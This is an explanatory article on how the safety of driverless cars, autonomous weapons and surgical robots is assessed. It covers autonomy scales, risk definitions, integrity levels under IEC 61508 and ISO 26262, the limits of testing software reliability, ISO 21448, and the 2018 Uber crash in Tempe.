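# How the safety of driverless cars, autonomous weapons and surgical robots is assessed

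## Autonomous machines, harm and risk

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world without a human command for each action. Driverless cars are the best-known example. Some weapons are also autonomous, and surgical robots are partly so. All of these machines can injure or kill, so manufacturers, regulators, armies or hospitals have to judge whether they are safe, both before and after they go into use. They take most of their vocabulary from ordinary product safety, which suits autonomous machines fairly well, though it fits weapons less easily.

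### Degrees of autonomy

The word "autonomous" has no agreed definition. Some definitions of autonomous weapons are broad enough to include landmines, because a landmine senses a footstep and acts on it. In practice, each field classifies its machines by how much they leave to a person.

The usual scale of automation for cars has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues noted that medical robots had no such scale and proposed one, also with six levels.

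| Level | Cars (SAE International) | Surgical robots (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking | The robot follows the surgeon's commands |
| 1 | The system either steers or controls speed | The robot gives mechanical guidance while the surgeon keeps continuous control |
| 2 | The system does both; the driver watches the road and supervises | The robot carries out a task that the surgeon starts, such as a line of stitches |
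| 3 | The system does all the driving, within set conditions; a person takes over on request | The robot generates strategies; the surgeon selects or approves one |
| 4 | As Level 3, but the system can also bring the car to a safe stop without help | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a typical driver could drive | The robot performs a whole operation alone |

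Up to Level 2 on the car scale, the driver has to watch the road the whole time, because the system cannot recognise or respond to everything that may happen there. From Level 3 upwards the system watches the road, and SAE International calls it an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Product names do not reliably indicate the level. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 feature, while Waymo's robotaxis, which operate in selected cities, are at Level 4.

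Most surgical robots in use follow the movements of a surgeon's hands, sometimes scaling them down, which puts them at Level 0. Rajni Patel, one of Yang's co-authors, said in a Western University release (2017) that the technology then in use fell into the lowest two levels, and the university described fully human-controlled devices as the ones in wide use worldwide. The editorial already placed some devices and procedures at Level 3, but its examples include a powered artificial leg that adjusts to its wearer, so Patel's statement and the editorial's may not concern the same machines.

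Weapons have no numbered scale of autonomy. They are commonly classed by the human's role, in terms that Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. With a human "in the loop", a person must start each use of force. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can call it off. "Out of the loop" means that no human action is involved. Governments have argued for years about which of these weapons count as autonomous. In September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts agreed to characterise an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target with force, without intervention by the human operating it. Warships have carried weapons of roughly this kind since the 1970s. Radar-guided guns such as the American Phalanx find and fire on incoming missiles according to criteria the operator sets, because a missile leaves too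 little time for a person to approve each burst.

These scales help an assessor work out whose mistakes to look for, but none of them measures safety. A level on the car scale records what the manufacturer intended, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it. A person in a Level 3 car is still formally expected to take over even if they have fallen asleep. Similarly, a sailor may have the authority to stop a gun but only two seconds in which to use it. A higher level does not mean a better machine, and a car is not unsafe just because it turns out to belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harm from malfunction to rise as human oversight falls and the robot does more of the sensing, thinking and acting.

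### Operational design domain

A level also means little without the conditions in which the system is designed to work. These conditions, which include places, speeds, weather and traffic, are called its operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by a fixed route from a sea port to a depot 30 miles away, only by day.

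The domain can matter more than the level. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on closed courses, where barriers keep everything else out. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder task despite its lower level. The limits of a domain can also be unclear. For example, SAE International describes a motorway system that needs visible lane markings but can bridge a short stretch of worn paint by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. It asks the human to take over only when the gap goes on too long.

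A claim about the safety of a driverless car applies only to a particular set of operating conditions. A good record on dry city streets does not show that the car is safe in snow without further evidence. The same caution applies to a surgical robot tested on only one kind of operation, or an autonomous weapon tested only over open sea.

### Hazard, risk and exposure

Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Both definitions follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide to writing safety standards of any kind.

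A hazard can exist for years without hurting anybody. For example, a hypothetical surgical robot might have a defect that lets one arm move without a command. While the robot is in a locked storeroom, the arm is only a hazard. During an operation, the arm's tip lies beside a large blood vessel, which exposes the patient to the hazard. ISO/IEC call this a hazardous situation. If the arm then jerks, that is a hazardous event. The surgeon may still hit the emergency stop in time, or the arm may jerk away from the vessel. Otherwise the vessel tears, and this injury is the harm.

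Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The chain shows where the likelihood comes from. Suppose, still inventing, that the arm jerks in one operation in 1,000, that its tip is beside a large vessel on one in ten of those occasions, and that half of the jerks at such a moment tear the vessel. The probability of a tear in any one operation is then

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20,000.

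An engineer can reduce any of the three factors by making the jerk rarer, keeping the tip away from vessels or giving the surgeon a quicker way to stop the arm. Risk also depends on severity. If the same jerk could only graze the skin, the probability of harm might be identical, but the risk would be far smaller. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British product safety regulator, similarly defines risk in terms of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. It adds that some regulators use the likelihood that a product breaks the rules as a stand-in for the likelihood that it hurts someone. This is convenient, but it works only to the extent that products that break the rules are also the ones more likely to cause harm.

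Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. Under ISO/IEC's fixed order of priority, designers should first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on instructions to the user last, because guards can fail and people may not follow the manual. If a redesign of the invented arm prevented nine in ten tears, the residual risk would be one tear in 200,000 operations. ISO/IEC assume that every product carries some residual risk.

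All these figures are rates, which divide harm by exposure, the amount of activity over which the harm is counted: miles for cars, procedures for surgical robots, and hours or engagements for weapons (an engagement is one use of force against a target). Five torn vessels in a year could come from 100,000 operations, which would match the arm's rate before its redesign, or from 50, which would be unacceptably high. ISO/IEC also use "exposure" in a narrower sense, for a person's contact with a hazard, as when the patient lies under the arm. More operations mean more patients under the arm, but a count of operations does not show how often the tip came near a vessel.

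### Two definitions of safety

Engineers define safety as freedom from unreasonable risk, meaning risk that the society concerned judges unacceptable in its context. In everyday speech, by contrast, a safe machine is one that does no harm. ISO/IEC describe unreasonable risk as "not tolerable" and treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. ISO/IEC (1990) had already defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

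There are good reasons to prefer the second definition. If safety meant no harm, no car would be safe, with or without a driver, and people could not use the word to tell good cars from bad ones. The absence of harm is also known only afterwards, and it can be due to luck. A car with failing brakes may get its passengers home unharmed, but nobody would call the journey safe. Engineers can estimate risk before the first passenger gets in, which is when they have to decide whether the car is safe.

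The everyday definition is even harder to apply to surgery and war. A surgeon's cut is an injury that the patient accepts in order to be cured. Weapons are meant to cause harm, so the harm at issue is the unintended kind. The central case is an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack.

A drawback of the engineers' definition is that it puts a value judgement inside a technical word. A manufacturer can call a machine safe while expecting it to kill a certain number of people, but most listeners will take this to mean that it will kill no one. ISO/IEC call the popular reading a misunderstanding and advise writers of standards to avoid "safe" as a label wherever they can, for example by replacing "safety helmet" with "protective helmet".

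Lawmakers have adopted the engineers' sense of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. On June 24, 2026, the vehicle-rules forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. The systems must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). This second requirement helps define "unreasonable", although people can still dispute who counts as competent.

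### Three routes to harm

Harm can come from an autonomous machine in three ways, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Functional safety is the part of safety that concerns malfunctions. For example, a sensor in a surgical robot's joint could fail and keep reporting the last angle it measured. The controller would then register no movement, push harder and drive the instrument into tissue. Engineers assign each function an integrity level, which specifies how strictly they must protect it against failure.

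An autonomous machine can be unsafe even when all its parts work, because its design is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call this part of the field safety of the intended functionality. Suppose two people carry a large mirror across the street in front of a driverless car, and the car classifies the reflection as open road. Its cameras work and its software runs as written, so replacing parts would not protect them.

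In a third invented case, an enemy broadcasts false position signals to an armed drone, which then strikes a village well outside the area its operators had chosen. This is a failure of security, which means protection against people who deliberately misuse, alter or disable a system. Operational safety means freedom from unreasonable risk in ordinary use, when no one is attacking the system.

The safeguards in automated driving show why the second route is awkward. A Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop when a relevant part fails or when it is about to leave its operational design domain. In the case of the mirror, no part has failed and an ordinary city street in daylight is well inside the domain, so neither condition prompts the car to stop.

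The boundaries are not always clear. An attacker may do damage by making a part fail, for instance, and the sleeper in the Level 3 car is misusing the machine without attacking it. ISO/IEC call this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and expect designers to plan for it, because people predictably behave this way.

### Likelihood and acceptability

However harm might arise, an assessor has to estimate how likely and how severe it would be, and decide how much of it is acceptable. ISO/IEC separate these tasks into risk analysis, which identifies the hazards and estimates the risk, and risk evaluation, which then determines whether that risk is more than people should tolerate.

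The first question is one of fact, even where the facts are hard to get. More miles, better tests or a closer look at the software can show that an estimate is wrong. The second depends on what people value and what they get in return, so the answer can change even if the machine doesn't. ISO/IEC want the tolerable level of risk reviewed whenever new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable, which would tend to lower it. Yang and colleagues, however, expected patients and doctors to accept more risk from autonomous medical robots once self-driving cars had become common. Two surgeons might agree that the invented arm will tear one vessel in 200,000 operations and still disagree about whether to use it, and further trials of the arm would not settle their disagreement.

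## Failure rates and integrity levels

Engineers start estimating the likelihood of harm from malfunctions by looking at how often parts fail. Sensors, valves and circuit boards wear out or break, and a manufacturer that sells many identical copies can count these failures. The counts leave out harm from a machine in working order, such as the car that misidentified a mirror as open road.

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It deals with dangerous failures, which leave a safety function unable to do its job, such as when a surgical robot's emergency stop no longer stops the robot. An emergency stop that halts the robot for no reason has also failed, but usually in a safer way. For safety functions in frequent or constant use, the standard assigns a range of failure rates to each of four integrity levels.

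| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The standard for industrial machinery has the same bands but stops at level 3, according to *IEC 62061*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz. For functions that rarely have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, engineers count failures per demand instead.

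The rate for a whole function is the sum of the rates of the parts it needs, as Schneider Electric explains in *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*. Suppose a braking system's pedal sensor fails dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, its control unit at 3 × 10⁻⁸ and its valve at 1 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which falls within level 3. Engineers can duplicate a weak part. If two control units each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Separate housings and power supplies make independence a reasonable assumption for hardware.

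The rates have to be this low because fleets are large. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, cover 365 million hours a year. Even at one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, three or four cars would lose their brakes every year.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers who follow it first assume that something has failed, then ask how bad the consequences would be. The answer determines how strictly they must guard against the failure.

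The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, applied the method to automated lane centring, steering and brakes. Its analysts first listed driving situations, 201 of them for conventional brakes. They then rated the severity of the injuries, the exposure and the controllability for each hazard and situation. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, regardless of how often the part fails. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including the driver, passengers and pedestrians, to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

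| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
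| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

The engineer looks up the combination of the three classes in a table to find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers, where a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough. A hazard with a zero in any class also gets no integrity level. If a hazard gets different levels in different situations, the strictest one applies.

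Suppose a car loses its brakes at city speed (the ratings in this example are invented). It may kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time in towns, so exposure is E4. An attentive driver can still use the parking brake, a lower gear and the steering wheel, which might justify a controllability rating of C2. C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the brakes need level C.

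Without a driver to pull the parking brake, controllability worsens from C2 to C3 and the sum rises to 10. The same failure in the same street now requires level D, and the target for random hardware failures tightens from fewer than one in 10 million hours to fewer than one in 100 million. This tenfold reduction roughly offsets the loss of the driver, because at C2 at most about one brake failure in ten should end in harm, whereas without a driver every one might.

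The C3 rating for a driverless car is partly a guess, because Volpe's analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, where some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. They chose C3, the most cautious class, because they did not assume that another system would step in. Level 2 was also hard to rate, because its design relies on a driver who can take over at once, and research on human attention suggests that drivers may not be ready to do so. The analysts therefore rated Level 2 systems twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one, and treated inattention as foreseeable misuse.

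Controllability is hard to assess even for ordinary cars. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from the motor manufacturer Protean Electric, identifies it as the critical factor in the rating and finds little guidance on what evidence would justify a particular class. A difference of one class can change the rating from level C to level D, so a judgement about what drivers can usually do may determine whether a manufacturer has to meet a hardware target ten times stricter.

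### Two probabilities in surgery

Makers of surgical robots follow ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. It splits the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. For the invented robot arm, P1 is the 1/1,000 chance of a jerk multiplied by the 1/10 chance that the tip is then beside a large vessel, which is 1/10,000. P2 is the 1/2 chance that such a jerk tears the vessel. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives a P of 1/20,000, as before.

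The split is useful because an engineer can estimate how often the arm will jerk, while a surgeon is better placed to judge what a jerk would do to the tissue. The same hazardous situation can also lead to more than one harm, each with its own P2. If four in ten jerks only bruise the vessel, the probability of a bruise is 1/10,000 × 4/10, or 1/25,000, and the manufacturer assesses that lesser risk separately.

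### Risk matrices in the military

The American armed forces use *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a standard for the safety of weapons, vehicles and other equipment. Its process also applies to hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes, a guide to American defence procurement. Assessors sort each hazard by severity into one of four categories:

- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million.
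- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** a lesser injury or loss.

Environmental damage also counts. The assessors then estimate the mishap's probability over the life of an item and look up the risk in a matrix. The numbers in the first column are the standard's suggested values.

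| Probability over the life of an item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
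| E. Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, F, is for hazards that designers have eliminated. An unintended engagement that kills someone is catastrophic, so it can never rate as Low, however improbable.

Matrices like this one are easy to use, but the risk analyst Tony Cox argued in 2008 that they can mislead. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth. It may give very different risks the same rating, or even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

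The military matrix can also give a hazard with a smaller expected loss the higher risk rating. Suppose one hazard has a probability of 2 in a million and would cost $10 million. It is remote and catastrophic, so it rates as Serious, although its expected loss is only $20. Another has a probability of 9 in 10,000 and would cost $9 million. It is remote and critical, so it rates as Medium, but its expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much. This happens because the bands are wide, with "remote" covering a thousandfold range of probabilities.

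In this invented pair, the rarer hazard is also the more severe one. Cox found that where rarer hazards are generally more severe, a matrix can do worse than ranking the hazards at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that discusses his paper, points out that this pattern is quite common, since many situations combine frequent small mishaps with rare large ones. Autonomous machines probably fit the pattern, because a car scrapes a kerb far more often than it kills someone. The criticism is strongest when an assessor has real numbers and discards them to fill in a matrix. If the assessor has only a rough judgement, multiplying invented probabilities would be little better than using a matrix.

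### Why testing cannot show very low software failure rates

All these methods need an estimate of how often something fails, which is very hard to get for software. Software does not wear out. A fault in a program is present in every copy from the first day and causes the same error whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers call such faults systematic. Adding a second control unit that runs the same program does not protect against them.

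One might conclude that software has no failure rate at all, since it is either correct or not. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), pointed out that a program in use still fails in a random-looking way, because the outside world feeds it unpredictable inputs. If it goes wrong on any one input with probability p, it will fail at least once in n inputs with probability

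1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The two NASA researchers considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. The system handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per mission, so p, the probability of failure on each input, must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

This requirement means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait, on average, 1.14 million years for a failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Relaxing the target to one failure in a billion hours divides these figures by ten, but a test with ten copies would still take more than 11,000 years. A single failure would also be weak evidence of the failure rate, so a proper test would have to run for longer.

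Testers normally fix the faults they find, and the resulting improvement can be extrapolated to estimate how much more testing a program needs. Butler and Finelli did this for an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as testers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years because the remaining faults so rarely cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reported the same diminishing returns and cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most models of this kind leave out.

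Another idea is to use redundancy, which works for hardware. Several teams write the same program separately, and the machine follows the majority of their outputs. If three versions each err on one input in a million and do so independently, two of them will err together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But separate teams make related mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to the inputs, since a case that is difficult for one team is likely to be difficult for the others. They accept that extra versions improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

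Tests also could not confirm a developer's claim that a particular set of versions fails independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, the system would be about a thousand times less reliable than its designers believed, and a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

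Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking how confident an observer should be after a test without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program, the probability that it survives a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand faultless hours give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of another billion requires a billion faultless hours. Someone who starts out confident in the program needs less testing, but then the confidence comes mostly from the starting assumption. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million faultless hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe from the start that the program will run for a million hours without a fault.

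These arguments concern very low failure rates and don't rule out measuring modest ones. Systems that rarely receive inputs are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could be enough for a program that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. This doesn't help with a flight-control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second, and it is unlikely to help much with a car's steering.

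### Rigour in place of a rate

Most standards deal with the problem by prescribing how carefully developers must work. The standard for software in civil airliners explicitly sets no error rates, on the grounds that no available method gives enough confidence in them. Under ISO 26262, the target of one failure in 100 million hours for the driverless car's brakes covers only random hardware failures. For the braking software, level D means stricter methods of design, review and testing. IEC 61508 also has separate requirements for software development. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

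Medical-device developers use a cruder rule when they classify software under IEC 62304. They assume that it will fail, with a probability of 1. If a software fault makes the hypothetical arm jerk, the factor of 1/1,000 is replaced by 1, and the probability of a torn vessel becomes 1/10 × 1/2, or one in 20. Developers expect fewer injuries than this, but the rule prevents a manufacturer from avoiding strict development by claiming, without evidence, that the fault is rare.

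In *MIL-STD-882E* the grade depends on how much authority the software has over hazardous equipment.

| Software control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of a planned intervention to prevent a mishap |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
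| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no mishap follows if the operator does not act on it |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety-related information |

Assessors combine the category with the severity of the possible harm to decide how much analysis and testing the developers must do. For category 1 software that could kill someone, the developers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Category 4 software that could cause critical harm needs only safety-specific testing. This method suits autonomous weapons better than a failure rate does, because an assessor can usually establish what a program controls. Some systems are still hard to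 categorise. A ship's gun that gives a sailor two seconds to stop it, for example, might belong in category 1 or 2, depending on whether that is enough time to intervene effectively.

Nobody has shown how to convert the rigour that these schemes require into a probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable program all n times it has been used. For an observer with no earlier opinion, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves one chance in 12 that the next program falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that somebody knows the ten programs met their targets, which testing could not establish. Rigorous development may well remove many faults, but a regulator who reads "level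 D" on a braking program cannot tell whether it will fail once in a million hours or once in a billion.

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory thought that engineers had given up too readily on quantifying software reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. His argument is compatible with the earlier results, since neither pair of researchers denied that the reliability of some software can be measured.

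If very low failure rates cannot be proven, designers can try to avoid depending on them. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which no assessor may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety has to come from separate mechanisms. They also thought a moderately reliable surgical robot would often reduce the existing risk, because surgeons make mistakes fairly often and a robot could operate where they cannot. A driverless car has no one aboard to make up for faulty software, so a comparable design would need a simple emergency brake that can stop the car independently of the driving software.

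## Harm from a machine that works as designed

The failure analysis in ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe if it behaves as intended, so it would miss the danger from a car that mistakes a mirror for open road. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where that assumption is wrong. It applies to road vehicles from Level 1 to Level 5 and excludes broken parts and cyberattacks, which other standards cover.

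ISO traces such harm to weaknesses in a car's specification or its performance. For example, designers may leave an uncommon road sign out of the specification, so the car cannot interpret it. Performance is inadequate if a sensor's range is too short or a processor is too slow.

A weakness may have no effect for years until the car meets a triggering condition, a specific circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. Someone gets hurt only if other circumstances are also unfavourable, such as another driver following too closely to stop.

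People can also create the triggering condition. If a driver switches on a motorway system in a town, it may not respond to a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 car cannot correct the car's errors but does not cause them. ISO calls this indirect misuse.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they lead to dangerous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

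| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car copes, and the developers know it | The car may behave dangerously, and the developers know it |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car may behave dangerously, and nobody knows it |

Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios directly. If a camera cannot pick out pedestrians against a low sun, they can add radar, keep the car off the road at those hours or hand control to a person. They then estimate whether the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. They may derive this criterion from traffic statistics.

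The unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because nobody can evaluate them one by one. Developers look for them by driving in many different conditions and by varying the details of known scenarios, systematically or at random. Each one they find becomes a known hazard that they can work on. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must then use statistical tests to show that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is low enough. A test might require the car to complete an endurance run of a set number of hours without behaving dangerously.

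The number of scenarios in an area is a poor guide to its risk. A thousand situations that each arise once in a billion miles will together arise once in a million miles. A single dangerous situation that arises once every 10,000 miles is 100 times as frequent as all of them combined.

A triggering condition may also tend to occur when it can do the most damage. Suppose that low sun blinds a camera in 1% of driving hours, and that children are crossing the road in 2%. If these were independent, they would coincide in 1% × 2% of hours, or one in 5,000. But if low sun blinds the camera in a quarter of the hours when children cross, because they walk to school early on winter mornings, the two coincide in 2% × 1/4 of hours, or one in 200. That is 25 times as often. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence.

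The work continues after the car goes on sale, because traffic changes over time and new triggering conditions are discovered. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), it includes checking whether the developers' estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence of events.

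| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
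| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The wait ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

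The radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which left the car plenty of room to stop. A car travelling at speed v with a constant deceleration a stops within v²/2a. At 44.3 mph (19.8 metres per second) and the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 19.8²/14, or 28 metres.

The car did not brake because the software did not predict that she would cross its path. It normally predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as staying in lane for a vehicle. But each time the software changed its label for an object, it discarded the past positions. The developers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently labelled her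 a pedestrian, which it never did.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before emergency braking, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber expected the operator to take over in the meantime, but the car did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible.

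At the recorded speeds, the car covered about 22 metres in those 1.2 seconds. To stop within that distance from 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), it would have had to decelerate at 19.3²/(2 × 22), or about 8.5 metres per second squared. Tempe police estimated that the car could average about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so it might just have stopped if its brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take time to reach full force, and the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared was too low to stop the car in that distance anyway.

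The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, an independent brake of the kind that can make up for faulty driving software. Uber had disabled it in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but in a British track test, a car of the same model also either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly.

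A failure-rate analysis would have caught almost none of these problems. The NTSB found no relevant mechanical defects, and the driving system reported no failures during the trip. Even with perfectly reliable parts, the software would have discarded Herzberg's past positions, made no provision for her crossing and waited a second before braking. An analyst might have questioned the loss of the Volvo's emergency braking, because it removed a backup. The controllability rating would have considered the operator, but only her ability to respond when something broke. An analyst who treated inattention as foreseeable misuse would have given that ability little weight.

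A search for triggering conditions would have been more likely to find the problem. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they had encountered some on the road, so the developers had left a known scenario out of the specification. ISO 21448 did not yet exist in 2018, but Uber could have identified this scenario without it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep past positions, allow for jaywalking and brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

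### The human as a safeguard

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up only one second before it. In a police test four days later, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

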